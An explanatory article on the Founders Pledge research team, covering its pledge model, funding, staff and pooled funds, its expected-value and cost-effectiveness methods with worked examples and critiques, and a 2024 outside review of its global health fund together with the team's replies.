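# The Founders Pledge research team: its people, methods and recommendations

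## The organisation, its researchers and the ideas they work with

Founders Pledge is a charity that asks entrepreneurs and investors, most of them in technology, to promise part of their personal wealth to charity, and then advises them on where to give it. It grew out of Founders Forum, a European network of technology entrepreneurs, in 2015. It now works through nonprofits in the UK, the US and Germany, and the British parent has its registered office in London. David Goldberg, the founder, ran it for its first decade. In early 2026 the chief operating officer, Charlotte Monico, became chief executive and Goldberg became president, a change he explained in *Change and Continuity*. The charity employs its own researchers, and non-members can also use their work or give to the funds they run.

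### The pledge and who pays for the charity

Joining is free. A member who owns shares in a company pledges a percentage of what they personally make when they sell. A member who already has the money can pledge a fixed sum instead. Founders Pledge's *FAQ* puts the minimum at 5% of future proceeds and the average at over 10%, and a few serial entrepreneurs pledge everything. If the company fails or the founder never makes money from the shares, the pledge is void.

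It is less clear how tightly the pledge binds the others. The FAQ describes a "personal commitment" and an "intention-setting mechanism", with Founders Pledge as a sort of accountability partner, and does not mention legal enforcement. Members also choose where the money goes, so the research team can persuade them but cannot direct their giving. Gifts to any nonprofit count, including a member's own foundation, but gifts to political parties and candidates do not. Many members use a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money already committed to charity until the donor picks the recipients.

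As of October 2026, according to Founders Pledge's *Our story*, over 2,300 members from more than 50 countries had pledged more than $13.6 billion and donated over $2 billion. Eighteen months earlier, 2,050 members had pledged $11.5 billion and donated $1.5 billion. The pledged total is uncertain because part of it depends on shares that members have yet to sell. Most of the donated money went to organisations the researchers had not recommended. The relevant figure for judging the research is the amount that went to recommended organisations, which Founders Pledge put in July 2025 at over $323 million over ten years, roughly a fifth of what members had donated by then.

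The money is also spread unevenly across years and donors. Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2024 records more than $143 million granted to recommended organisations that year, nearly half of the $298 million moved since the beginning. Over $85 million of the 2024 total came through a programme for very wealthy donors, who develop research questions with the team. The trustees list dependence on a small number of donors as a principal risk.

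Founders Pledge takes no cut of pledges, so it needs other funding for its running costs. Members paid over 45.5% of these costs in 2025, up from over 30% in 2024, the figure given in an earlier edition of the charity's *Our story*. The 2024 accounts give a different split, with members supplying 53% and non-members 47%. *Our story* reports a share of operating expenses, while the accounts report shares of the money raised to meet them, which may fully explain the difference.

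Founders Pledge's best-documented outside backer is Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It had given over $8.7 million by May 2022, according to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, and Founders Pledge's *Latest news* records a further $4 million in April 2025. This funding is relevant because the team presents its independence from the largest funders as an advantage in its work on global catastrophic risks (GCRs), which are risks of worldwide harm, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

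### Two jobs and a set of funds

Founders Pledge's *How we think about charity evaluation* describes the research team as both an in-house think tank and a charity evaluator. The team studies large problems and what philanthropy could do about them, and it assesses the organisations working on those problems and recommends the best. These roles depend on each other. For example, a researcher who has not worked out which approaches to air pollution are promising has little basis for ranking air-pollution charities. The team says it has no preference among countries, topics or beneficiaries except where the choice affects how much good a donation does, and it counts suffering equally wherever and whenever it occurs.

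Advisers then take the recommendations to members. At the end of 2024, 96 recommendations were active, with room for about $2.5 billion in total funding, the team estimated. That was roughly seventeen times what donors gave to recommended organisations that year.

The other outlet is a set of pooled funds, which combine many donors' money. A manager, typically a member of the research team, chooses the grants, which gives the researchers direct control that they lack over members' own giving. The dates below come from launch announcements, the EA Forum and Devex's *Philanthropic initiative launches long-term fund to replace USAID stopgap*. The funds' current status comes from Founders Pledge's *Our Funds*.

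| Fund | Launched | Purpose and status |
|---|---|---|
| Global Health and Development Fund | October 2020 | Health and incomes in poor countries; no longer on the list under this name |
| Climate Fund | October 2020 | Neglected climate solutions; open |
| Patient Philanthropy Fund | 2021 | Invests donations for use decades or more from now; open |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Fund | 2022 | Nuclear war, pandemics, advanced AI and great-power conflict; open |
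| Rapid Response Fund | February 2025 | Gaps left by cuts to US foreign aid; closed August 2025 |
| Catalytic Impact Fund | About September 2025 | Lasting gains in global health and development; open |

The Patient Philanthropy Fund began with $1 million and a goal of reaching $100 million within ten years. Its managers hold the money until they find an unusually good moment to spend it, while the other funds aim to grant what they receive quickly, often within a year. Founders Pledge's ten-year impact report also lists an Animal Welfare Fund, which is absent from the current list, and a past COVID-19 fund that raised and distributed $4.6 million. According to the report, donors had put $72.6 million into the funds, and the funds had granted $41.3 million. A $40 million gift to the Climate Fund in 2024 probably accounts for much of the difference.

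### The researchers

The early team members' dates are the hardest to establish. *John Halstead*, a biography from GovAI, the AI-policy institute where he now works, lists Founders Pledge among his earlier employers but gives no years. Halstead trained as a political philosopher at Oxford. Stephen Clare was an applied researcher at Founders Pledge and later joined the Forethought Foundation, a research institute, according to his own profile, *Stephen Clare*. He was on the team by October 2020, when he co-wrote the announcement of the global health fund, but the dates he joined and left are not public.

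Sjir Hoeijmakers was a senior researcher at Founders Pledge, where he worked on women's empowerment, subjective well-being and the best timing for donations. His work on timing resulted in the Patient Philanthropy Fund, whose creation he led. His starting date is not public. According to Giving What We Can's *Sjir Hoeijmakers*, he joined that charity, which promotes effective giving, in August 2022. He set up its programme to evaluate charity evaluators and has been its chief executive since November 2024.

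Johannes Ackva is the longest-serving researcher whose start date is known. He joined in autumn 2019 after five years at a think tank advising on climate policy. He has led the climate work since 2020 and built the Climate Fund and the team around it. Matt Lerner took over the whole research team in July 2021. Founders Pledge's *Matt Lerner* describes him as a quantitative social scientist who had worked as a data scientist and journalist at the World Bank and the *Economist*.

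Tom Barnes and Christian Ruhl joined that autumn. Barnes, a researcher, went on secondment to the UK government in 2024 as an expert on AI policy. Ruhl came in November from a global-affairs think tank at the University of Pennsylvania, and went on to lead the GCR work and manage its fund. Founders Pledge's *Christian Ruhl* still lists Ruhl in that post, but Coefficient Giving's *Christian Ruhl* gives June 2025 as Ruhl's start date there, so Ruhl probably left Founders Pledge around then.

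There is less evidence of when Rosie Bettle, an applied researcher in global health with a doctorate in cognitive evolution, worked at Founders Pledge. Comments under Bettle's profile, *Rosie_Bettle*, indicate that Bettle was working on the team's reports in March 2023. Founders Pledge's *Meet the team* list did not include Bettle in December 2025, but this is only weak evidence that Bettle had left by then, because the list also omitted Caitlin McGugan, who had joined in May 2025.

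Of the 73 people on the list, about 13 held research posts or led a cause area, which gives a fair idea of the team's size. Katrina Sill leads global health and development and manages its fund. She came from Innovations for Poverty Action, a research nonprofit, and before that ran applied research for an agricultural charity in Tanzania. Her start date is not public. McGugan, a senior researcher and development economist, had spent six years at the charity evaluator GiveWell and also assessed early-stage projects for USAID, the American aid agency. Harry Street, who joined in 2024, works with them. Stan Pinsent also joined in 2024 and works with Ackva on climate. Vadim Albinsky, who previously worked in banks and hedge funds, leads research into emerging areas. His start date is not public either. Sammy Martin, who had worked on forecasting AI catastrophes, joined in 2025 and is now the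 senior researcher on GCRs.

The record of who has led the GCR programme is confusing. Founders Pledge announced Libbie Prescott as its new lead in January 2026, though the December staff list already gave her that title. Founders Pledge's *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott* describes a molecular biologist who had been a US diplomat and a programme director at the US National Academies. By July, Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* listed Lerner as programme lead and left Prescott out of the team. Her biography was still online in November with the old title, but that does not show she was still in the role, because Ruhl's was also online long after Ruhl had left. Founders Pledge has published no departure date for her. GCR grants made since early 2025 may therefore reflect any of three people's judgement, whereas one person has led the climate work throughout.

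### Expected value, counterfactual impact and marginal value

These researchers work on very different problems but share a few ideas from economics and statistics. One is expected value, a single number for an uncertain outcome, calculated by multiplying each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. The team illustrates it with two imaginary charities, each asking for $1,000.

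- Charity A has a 50% chance of saving two lives, a 40% chance of saving five and a 10% chance of saving none. Its expected value is (0.5 × 2) + (0.4 × 5) + (0.1 × 0) = 3 lives.
- Charity B has a 30% chance of saving ten lives, a 20% chance of saving five and a 50% chance of saving none. Its expected value is (0.3 × 10) + (0.2 × 5) + (0.5 × 0) = 4 lives.

The team would fund B, even though half the time the money achieves nothing. Many people balk at this, and for a single donation their discomfort has some basis. If the two outcomes are independent, A does better than B 45% of the time, B does better than A only 42% of the time, and they tie the rest of the time. B's advantage comes entirely from the size of its successes.

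Founders Pledge answers that it makes many such choices and wants the best total. If the choice is repeated a hundred times with independent outcomes, B's expected total is 400 lives, compared with 300 for A, and B beats A about 98% of the time.

This defence needs the bets to be numerous, of similar size and unlikely to fail together. A global health fund can come close to meeting these conditions, but policy advocacy often can't. There, the team may be trying to judge whether a campaign's chance of success is 1% or 0.001%, a difference that changes the expected value a thousandfold. If a fund makes fifty independent grants, each with a 1% chance of a huge success, there is still a 60% chance that all of them fail. The grants might still be excellent bets, but the fund's results would be poor evidence of whether they were. Anyone who accepts expected value in such cases is accepting it as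 a principle for how to choose, with little support from the law of averages.

An expected value calculation should count only a grant's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. If another donor would have paid for the same bednets on the same day, the grant bought no extra protection, however many lives the nets saved. It may have freed the other donor's money for something else, in which case its impact is whatever that money did. A randomised trial measures this kind of difference directly, by comparing people who received a programme with similar people who did not. Where no trial exists, the researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the programme.

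In the charity's ten-year report, Goldberg wrote that $35 had been donated to charity for every $1 spent on operations, and that in 2024 $16 had been granted to recommended organisations for every $1. Both ratios use total giving, including money that would have been given anyway. Some members would have given without a pledge, and some donors would have found the Against Malaria Foundation, a bednet charity the team recommends, by themselves. If half the money would have gone to charity anyway, the $35 becomes $17.50. The trustees define the charity's key output as *additional* money moved to its recommendations, which is the right quantity, but neither ratio measures it.

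Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar a charity receives. It matters to donors because new donations can only fund future work. Suppose a vaccination charity has saved a life for every $4,000 spent so far, but has already reached all the easy districts, so saving the next life will cost $8,000. A new donor would do half as much good per dollar as the charity's average record suggests.

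The team distinguishes several patterns in the returns on extra funding. Returns can stay roughly constant, as with the Against Malaria Foundation, which has low fixed costs and a vast number of people still to reach. They can fall, because charities tend to do their best work first. They can rise when new money lets a charity do something better than its existing programme, and the team gives the example of the Clean Air Task Force, a climate advocacy group, expanding into new regions. They can also be zero if a charity already has more money than it can use, which the team thinks is much more common than donors imagine.

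For that reason the team tends not to recommend charities that are unusually good at raising money, even when they do good work. It also sometimes advises donors to restrict a gift to one programme when it believes that programme far outperforms the charity's other work.

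## Choosing problems and selecting organisations

The researchers begin with a problem, work out which approaches to it are promising, and then look for organisations. Founders Pledge's *Our approach to charity* says this is more efficient than reviewing every charity in a field. The team admits that it may miss some excellent organisations this way. An investigation takes two to six months from the first look at a problem to the final recommendations.

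### From an idea to a recommendation

Ideas come from researchers the team trusts, expert networks, academic journals and organisations the team comes across in its work. Charities can also apply for funding. In September 2019 Halstead asked EA Forum readers what Founders Pledge should research. The team makes educated guesses about which ideas are worth pursuing, and considers whether someone else is better placed to do the work. Its researchers also keep some time for topics of their own choosing.

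Founders Pledge's *Our methodology* defines three measures for comparing problems. Scale is the size of a problem or the number of lives it affects. Tractability is whether proven or plausible solutions exist. Neglectedness depends on how much funding the problem already gets. For example, mental illness causes twice the disease burden of HIV but gets a fiftieth as much development aid, or about a hundredth as much per unit of burden.

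Effective altruists often define the measures so that multiplying them gives the marginal value of a donation:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more funding) × (% more funding per extra dollar)

Suppose ending a disease would save a million years of healthy life, donors spend $10 million a year on it, and 1% more funding would solve another 0.05% of the problem. An extra $100,000 is 1% more funding, so it would save 500 healthy years at $200 each. If donors already spent $100 million a year and nothing else changed, the same gift would save 50 years at $2,000 each.

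In October 2019, Halstead argued on the EA Forum that a direct estimate of cost-effectiveness is better than this method whenever one is workable, because donors ultimately care about marginal cost-effectiveness. A commenter replied that the separate parts are sometimes easier to estimate and check than the whole. The team's procedure accommodates both views, using rough measures to choose a problem and direct estimates, where possible, to choose a charity.

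The researcher next reviews the literature, which takes from two days to two months. By the end, they should know the field's main concepts and disputes, which data are reliable, and who the experts are. The researcher then interviews experts with a range of opinions and traces the evidence behind their views, which helps the researcher notice when several experts are relying on the same study.

The team then decides whether a donor could make a difference. It needs a plausible, evidence-backed way to reduce the problem, but not yet a charity ready to take the money. If the answer is yes, the researchers draw up a long list of charities from experts, like-minded philanthropists and internet searches. They judge each charity on six criteria:

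1. What it has achieved so far
2. How capable its people are
3. Whether it could put more money to good use
4. How promising its planned projects are
5. How good the evidence is that it achieves a lot per dollar
6. Whether background checks raise any worries, for example about its openness

Usually 3 to 10 organisations reach the shortlist. The researchers assess these in more depth against the same criteria and roughly model what extra money would achieve. They spend around 20 research days on each organisation they recommend.

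The team weighs its criteria differently for different charities. If a charity delivers something testable, such as vaccines, the team looks especially closely at its monitoring and published evaluations. With a policy group, it treats past wins mainly as a sign of competence, because political opportunities come and go. The team has also directed seed money to several new organisations with no track record, including Global Shield, which lobbies governments to prepare for global catastrophes.

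For Founders Pledge's *Women's empowerment report*, the researchers divided the field into 12 subfields, interviewed 20 experts and chose 11 promising interventions. They then cut a list of 163 charities to 15, recommended three and provisionally recommended a fourth, No Means No Worldwide, which runs courses to prevent sexual assault. They estimated that it spent between $9 and $757 per assault prevented, and were waiting for an independent evaluation.

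By the time of its 2024 impact report, the team had identified 179 top charities and projects, according to Founders Pledge's *Our unique ingredients*. This is probably a running total, since only 96 recommendations were active at the end of that year. Members had supported over 1,772 charities and projects by then, Goldberg wrote. Vetting all 179 at 20 days each would take about 16 working years, but the team also recommends charities that GiveWell has already vetted. By March 2026, donors had given about $493 million to the team's recommendations, according to *Impact Summary* (2026).

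### Whether searching pays

The team puts this much work into selection because it thinks the best charities can be 10, 100 or even 1,000 times as effective as the rest. To explain why, Founders Pledge describes 1,000 imaginary charities. Each saves between 1 and 100 lives and costs between $1,000 and $100,000. All values are equally likely, and the number of lives saved doesn't depend on the cost. The team says the top 5% are about 3 times as cost-effective as the average, the top 1% are 40 times as cost-effective, and the top 0.1% are about 100 times as cost-effective.

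The last figure is impossible, because the best conceivable charity in this example saves 100 lives for $1,000, which is only about 43 times the average.

The correct figures take a little geometry. Plot each charity's cost, in thousands of dollars, against the lives it saves, and all the charities fall in a square with sides of 99. For any r of 1 or more, those saving more than r lives per $1,000 fall in a right-angled triangle with sides of 100 − r and 100/r − 1. Dividing the triangle's area by the square's gives the chance that a charity beats r:

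(100 − r)² / (2r × 99²)

The average is 50.5 × ln(100)/99, or about 2.35 lives per $1,000.

| Group | Lives per $1,000 needed to enter it | Multiple of the average | Founders Pledge's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 8.5 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Top 1% | 27 | 12 | 40 |
| Top 0.1% | 64 | 27 | 100 |

The team's figures also do not match a comparison with the median charity, which saves one life per $1,000. That comparison gives multiples of 8.5, 27 and 64.

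So the long tail is real but thinner than the team says. The best charities in the example are also very small. A charity can only reach the top 1% if it costs less than about $3,700, so the ten charities in that group could use less than $37,000 in total. A donor with $1 million who could identify the best charities would have to fund about 114 of them, and would save about 7.8 lives per $1,000. Spreading the money over all 1,000 charities in proportion to their costs would save about one life per $1,000. Searching therefore makes this donor about eight times as effective, whereas Founders Pledge tells readers that a $1 million philanthropist can in effect become a $100 million one.

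The example also depends on cost and results being unrelated. The team calls this very realistic, because some places are expensive to work in and some programmes need more staff. But larger budgets usually reach more people, and the tail becomes thinner the more closely results follow spending.

Comparisons of real programmes are better evidence of how much programmes differ. In tests compiled by J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomised trials, smaller classes and free textbooks did not improve learning. Among the education programmes that did work, the best had 1,000 times as much effect per dollar as the worst. The team accepts that the true gap is smaller, because the data are noisy and results vary from place to place. Donors who would otherwise have chosen a typical programme also gain less than the gap between best and worst suggests. Still, making a $1 million grant three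 times as effective would be worth far more than the cost of 20 days of research.

### Mass media campaigns

In November 2022 Bettle published an investigation into whether radio and television campaigns could improve health in poorer countries cheaply enough to deserve funding. GiveWell had already looked at Development Media International (DMI), a charity that runs such campaigns, and decided not to go further because the evidence that the broadcasts reduced child deaths was weak.

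The main evidence came from a trial in Burkina Faso. DMI broadcast advice on recognising pneumonia, malaria and severe diarrhoea in seven areas, which were compared with seven others. Child deaths fell in both groups, and the researchers found no effect of the broadcasts on mortality (risk ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.22). But they estimated that the broadcasts raised clinic visits for young children by 35% in the first year.

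Bettle calculated that if the broadcasts had cut deaths by 5%, a trial of only 14 areas would have had a 3% to 10% chance of detecting it. The null result is therefore very weak evidence against an effect of that size, and even a small effect can make the campaign cost-effective because radio is so cheap. At Bettle's cost of $7 per parent or pregnant woman reached, if 2% act on the advice and one in a hundred of those saves a child's life by doing so, the campaign saves a life for $35,000. This just met the team's threshold at the time, $38,571 per child's life, which Bettle derived from the value of cash transfers by the charity GiveDirectly. Bettle later noted that the $7 included the cost of running the trial, and that broadcasting alone cost around £0.11 a person.

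A second trial in Burkina Faso gave radios to women who had none. In areas with a family planning campaign, their use of modern contraception was 5.8 percentage points higher than that of women who got no radio. In areas without the campaign it was 5.2 points lower, so the effect of having a radio depends heavily on what people hear on it.

Bettle estimated in back-of-the-envelope calculations (BOTECs) that campaigns do 4 to 31 times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly. These estimates included discounts of about 40% for the risk that trial results would not carry over to other places. The highest figure was for a hypothetical campaign against partner violence. Family Empowerment Media, a contraception campaign in Nigeria that the team had already funded, scored about 27. Speculation about changing social norms added little to that score, which was still 23 without any lasting effects.

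Bettle concluded that the area was promising but risky, and recommended investigating individual charities. One commenter objected to treating mass media as a single intervention, since campaigns are easy to do badly, can cause harm and may not work in another culture. Bettle agreed that the findings did not justify funding campaigns in general. Later the co-founder of NOVAH, a charity that makes radio dramas against partner violence in Rwanda, praised the research in *Mass media interventions’ high potential, and why they shouldn’t be overlooked*, but called campaigns hard to design and evaluate. NOVAH has since begun a randomised trial with 2,400 couples, whose results will be better evidence than a practitioner's endorsement.

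### Oral health care

Bettle's other 2022 investigation, *Oral healthcare in LMIC is a promising new cause area*, covered low- and middle-income countries. Surveys there suggested that about half of people had suffered dental pain. Bettle lowered this to 30% a year to allow for biased samples, then assumed that half of those people had moderate or severe pain.

The evidence that oral health is neglected was mixed. Chad had three dentists, while Belgium, with fewer people, had 12,751. But European countries spend 6–10% of their health budgets on dental care, although oral diseases account for only about 0.9% of the world's disease burden. In every country, the oral disease burden per dentist was lower than the burden of other diseases per doctor. Bettle argued that the standard measure understates the burden of oral disease, because it gives toothache the same weight as mild acne even though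 patients rate dental pain almost as highly as migraine.

The most promising solution was to add fluoride to salt or milk. Bettle measured the benefit in WELLBYs, each equal to a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for a year, on a scale of 0 to 10. The estimated cost was $31 per WELLBY in the first year and $2 in later years, compared with $199 for GiveDirectly. When Bettle assumed that salt fluoridation worked only a tenth as well as in Uruguay, the costs rose to $167 and $21.

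These figures depend on how much dental pain lowers life satisfaction. Bettle found no data on this and instead averaged two estimates for chronic pain in general, 0.2 and 0.5 points, then cut the result by 80% because some dental problems are mild or clear up by themselves. The resulting estimate of 0.07 points is cautious but largely a guess.

In the comments, one reader argued that fluoride might harm the rest of the body and that even weak evidence of side effects should count. Bettle replied that the evidence of neurological harm was poor and concerned high concentrations, and continued to count the harm from side effects as zero. Bettle also sensibly advised using fluoride only where natural levels are low. But zero is hard to defend in an expected value calculation, because a small chance of a small harm can add up when a programme treats a whole population.

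Niger, Mali and Ethiopia were among the ten countries where Bettle found oral health most neglected, and all three already have some groundwater with too much fluoride. Founders Pledge's public summary, *Oral healthcare report*, recommends fluoridation without warning about places that already have too much. Bettle had also found no suitable charity to fund. GAIN, which adds iodine to salt, was not especially interested in adding fluoride.

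### Members' requests and crowded fields

Despite its stated neutrality between causes, the team researches some topics because members ask about them. In *Women's empowerment* (2018), his EA Forum post on the team's findings, Hoeijmakers acknowledged that members' interest was at least part of the reason for choosing the topic. He called such reports exceptions, made because the team quickly needed a basic range of recommendations and members asked many questions about certain causes.

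Using GiveWell's value judgements, Hoeijmakers thought that three of the four charities were probably better than GiveDirectly but not better than GiveWell's other recommendations. One commenter complained that the report should have said at the beginning that other causes were likely to be better. The team's 2019 revision made it clearer that donors might help women as much or more through charities that did not focus specifically on women.

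Member-driven research can still be justified by its impact. If a women's charity does half as much good per dollar as the best malaria charity, recommending it instead does more good only if it attracts more than twice as much money. The *2022 FP Impact Report* records that Founders Pledge advised 136 members that year and that they followed 60% of its recommendations. These figures don't show whether research on members' favourite causes brings in new money or diverts it from better charities.

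The team's preference for neglected problems also seems at odds with its work on climate change, which already gets a lot of money. Founders Pledge answers that donors misallocate much of this money and leave parts of the field underfunded. Bettle made a similar argument about oral health, which is well funded worldwide but not in Chad.

This reasoning can be right, but almost anything looks neglected if its boundaries are narrow enough. A commenter on Halstead's 2019 post imagined a single poor person who receives no aid. Helping that person is a completely neglected cause, yet it may do no more good than helping anyone else in poverty. Halstead replied that problems with no funding were an edge case and that the method needs some limits on what it compares. In a crowded field, the team therefore has to show that money would do more good in the underfunded part than elsewhere. Other donors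 may have overlooked that part, or they may have looked and found little worth funding.

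## Estimating cost-effectiveness in global health, and an outside check

The researchers estimate how much good a global health charity would do with another dollar. They work out what it costs to reach one more person, how much that person benefits, and how that benefit compares with other kinds of benefit. The Global Health and Development Fund made a grant only if it was estimated to do at least ten times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly's cash transfers ("10x GiveDirectly"). On the EA Forum, Bettle, who co-managed the fund, described a typical evaluation as about 25 pages plus a cost-effectiveness analysis. Urgent grants got a shorter report and often just a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

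### From a trial result to an expected effect

The estimate uses marginal cost, so it leaves out past expenses such as the trial that inflated Bettle's figure of $7 per person for DMI's radio campaigns. The estimated benefit usually comes from a randomised trial, and published trial results tend to be too high. Suppose a programme has a true effect of 0.2, and a small trial has a 20% chance of detecting an effect of that size. By luck the trial might measure 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, but only 0.3 would be statistically significant. Journals prefer to publish significant results, so readers would mostly see the result of 0.3.

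Bettle wrote the team's rules for correcting such results, Founders Pledge's *How do experimental effects translate to the real-world?*. They call for two discounts. The first is for internal reliability, which is whether an exact repeat of the trial would find the same effect. Bettle gathered seven estimates of how much of a published effect is real, drawn from replications and statistical corrections, which ranged from 46% to 72%. Bettle concluded that the reported effects of many trials should be cut to 50–60% of their size. The team calls this a 50–60% discount, though the number is the share that remains. Bettle thought that under 15% of trials also needed an allowance for the chance that the true effect runs the other way.

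The second discount is for external validity, or whether the programme would work as well somewhere else. There is much less evidence on this. The economist Eva Vivalt found that results from different places typically differed by about 99%, so an effect of 1 in one country could be close to 0 or 2 in another. Bettle treats that as an upper bound and asks researchers to reason about the mechanism. They consider whether people in the new place have the same need, whether participants behaved differently because someone was watching, and whether running the programme at a large scale will make staff less careful or have effects of its own.

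Bettle's worked example starts from a trial in which radio shows raised women's use of modern contraception by 5.9 percentage points.

- Internal reliability: dividing by 1.06 for the trial's limited size and 1.15 for possible bias leaves 82%, or 4.8 points.
- External validity: dividing by 1.2 because the women lived unusually close to clinics, by 1.2 because the shows may lose relevance as they spread, and by 1.05 for unforeseen effects at scale leaves 66% of that, or 3.2 points.

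The researcher also writes down a best guess from other evidence and averages it with the trial result. Bettle suggests giving the guess 80% of the weight if many trials support it, and perhaps 25% if it is shakier. This is a rough form of Bayesian updating, which means revising an earlier belief in proportion to the strength of new evidence. In the simplest version, the new evidence gets this weight:

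weight on new data = (variance of earlier estimate) ÷ (variance of earlier estimate + variance of new data)

The same rule can also be applied to a charity's own data. Suppose the researchers expect an effect of 3.2 points, give or take 1, and the charity's survey shows 6 points, give or take 2. The survey gets a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so the estimate rises only to 3.8. Even that may be too high if the survey had no comparison group, since some of the women might have started using contraception anyway.

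Discounts to a trial's measured effect can decide whether a charity gets funded. The team once rated DMI's child survival campaign as 12 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly. Bettle later kept 30% of the trial's effect after adjusting for internal reliability, then 54% of that after adjusting for external validity. This left 16% of the original effect, and the rating fell to 4 times.

### Moral weights and the 10x bar

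The team compares programmes as different as radio campaigns and cash transfers using a common unit, the income doubling, which is a doubling of one person's income for a year in a poor country. Founders Pledge's *Our approach to moral weights* describes how the team converts other benefits into this unit. The team first estimates how many WELLBYs an income doubling produces, using studies of cash transfers analysed by the Happier Lives Institute, a wellbeing research group. It then values a life by averaging three approaches: the figures GiveWell and Open Philanthropy use, the views of people in extreme poverty, and a utilitarian comparison of the happiness from cash with the happiness in the years saved. Finally, it converts lives into disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to a year of healthy life lost.

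*Moral Weights according to EA Orgs* (2023) collected the resulting values, which are the latest public set, and put them beside GiveWell's.

| Benefit | Founders Pledge | GiveWell |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling one person's income for a year | 1 | 1 |
| One WELLBY | 0.53 | none |
| One more year of life | 1.95 | 2.30 |
| Preventing the death of a child under 5 | 123.2 | 117.7 |
| Preventing the death of someone over 5 | 83.7 | 83.6 |

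The close match is weak evidence that the numbers are right. Lerner pointed out in the comments that the team had built its weights partly from GiveWell's and the Happier Lives Institute's.

Some of the weights are also less certain than they look. They imply that the team values a year of life at 3.7 WELLBYs (1.95 divided by 0.53). In the same comments, a Happier Lives Institute researcher put the value for someone with average life satisfaction in a poor country anywhere from −1 to 4, depending on how satisfied a person must be for life to be worth living. The team's value is near the top of that range. The team's single weight of 123.2 for all children under 5 is also crude. GiveWell uses 84 for a newborn and 134 for a five-year-old, so by GiveWell's weights the team would overvalue newborn care by nearly half.

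Lerner described the same chain of conversions at a workshop in March 2026, and conceded that the team's approach to wellbeing had perhaps "not kept pace" with its growth. According to The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026), the team switched to wellbeing measures for mental health because results changed with the choice of a "mild", "moderate" or "severe" DALY weight. The team is still unsure how to value treatment for schizophrenia. Lerner cares most about ranking charities correctly and spotting tenfold differences. But economists at the workshop reported that correcting for how Americans use a 0–100 satisfaction scale changed the value of having a job, measured in income, by a factor of five, and an error that large could easily change the ranking.

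The last step is to compare the charity with cash transfers. On Bettle's 2022 figures, $38,571 given to GiveDirectly did as much good as saving a child's life, so a charity that only saved children's lives would need to save each one for about $3,900 to reach 10x. A hypothetical programme that costs $2 per extra child and saved one child in every 1,000 in a trial would save a life for $2,000 before discounts, or 19x GiveDirectly. With the discounts from Bettle's radio example, the cost per life rises to about $3,700, or 10.5x, which just passes the 10x threshold.

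The programme passes only because Bettle applies a 20% discount by dividing by 1.2, which removes less than 17%. Taking off a full 20% twice, and then 5%, would lower its cost-effectiveness to 9.6x, and the fund would have to turn it down.

The cash benchmark can also change. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* now credits cash with preventing child deaths, based on a Kenyan trial in which deaths of children under 5 fell by 45%. If Founders Pledge adopts this view, every other charity's multiple will fall, even though its programme is no worse.

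### Charities that raise money for other charities

Some grantees don't run health programmes at all but persuade people to give to charities that do. Flynn-Do (2022), in *Giving Multipliers*, set out the team's formula for valuing them, which Hoeijmakers had largely developed:

net multiplier = gross multiplier × labour factor × quality factor

The gross multiplier is the money raised that donors would not otherwise have given, divided by operating costs. The labour factor adjusts for what altruistic staff could have earned and donated in other jobs. It equals 1/(1 + 2p), where p is the share of staff who have taken Giving What We Can's pledge to donate part of their income. The quality factor is the average quality of the charities that receive the money, on a scale where 1 means good enough for the team to fund.

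Flynn-Do's imaginary charity raises $10 per dollar spent, and seven of its ten employees have taken the pledge. Of every $100 raised, $30 goes to charities rated 1, $50 to charities rated 0.5 and $20 to charities rated 0.1, which gives an average rating of 0.57, weighted by dollars. The result is 10 × 0.42 × 0.57, or about 2.4. Anything above 1 is worth funding. For charities that collect pledges, the team counts five years of expected donations.

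Flynn-Do warned that such estimates could easily be off by a factor of two or three, so the imaginary charity might not pass. The formula also assumes that the donors would otherwise have done almost no good with the money. Oddly, the labour factor gives a charity staffed entirely by pledgers a third of the score of an identical one with none. This is because it counts what the pledgers gave up, but the pledge is a poor guide to what any particular person would have earned or donated.

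### The 2024 review

Giving What We Can used to recommend the global health fund simply because Founders Pledge ran it. In 2023 it began to examine evaluators before relying on them, and it evaluated this fund in 2024. Giving What We Can's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* says it spent about 10 researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. That is half the time Founders Pledge says it spends on each charity it recommends. The reviewers included Aidan Whitfield and Hoeijmakers, formerly of Founders Pledge.

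They checked three grants, choosing fairly large ones because they expected more careful work on them. Each estimate had a serious problem.

- The first estimate was 42x GiveDirectly. One input had an extra zero, which came to light when the team reused the calculation for a later grant. The corrected figure was 12x.
- The second applied a benefit for children above a certain age to the death rate for all children. Most child deaths happen in the first months of life, so this overstated the benefit by about 50%. The corrected figure was below 10x.
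- The third gave a new technology a 35% chance of being used on a large scale, with little justification. About six months later the team lowered this to 25% without explaining why. With 25%, the original estimate also falls below 10x.

Three grants are enough to give some evidence of how common the problems were. If only a fifth of the fund's estimates had faults this serious, three estimates picked at random would all have them less than 1% of the time. The three grants are much weaker evidence of how much good the grants did, because a badly argued grant can still turn out well.

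Giving What We Can decided not to recommend the fund because the evaluations did not reliably show that grants met the 10x bar, Bettle had left, and the reviewers saw too little internal checking to be confident that standards would hold under a successor. The reviewers thought the fund might already be competitive with GiveWell, and did not conclude that it was worse. They credited it with backing several promising young organisations before GiveWell did, and Giving What We Can kept it on its donation platform.

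### The replies

Lerner called the review very thorough but doubted that anyone except GiveWell could pass it. The fund is risk-neutral, meaning it cares about the average result and accepts failures. Its grants were often $50,000 to $200,000, and many were stopgaps for organisations short of cash. Spending weeks on a more precise cost-effectiveness estimate for one grant would take time away from finding the next. He also said that the calculations informed decisions but did not determine them.

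Bettle took responsibility for most of the errors. In the comments on Giving What We Can's *GWWC’s 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (2024), Bettle described the BOTECs as tools for quick decisions, with numbers that were probably wrong in both directions, and listed the fund's 20 grants since January 2023:

| Type of grant | Number |
|---|---|
| Organisations GiveWell already supported | 4 |
| Organisations GiveWell supported later | 3 |
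| Fundraising organisations | 4 |
| Advocacy | 2 |
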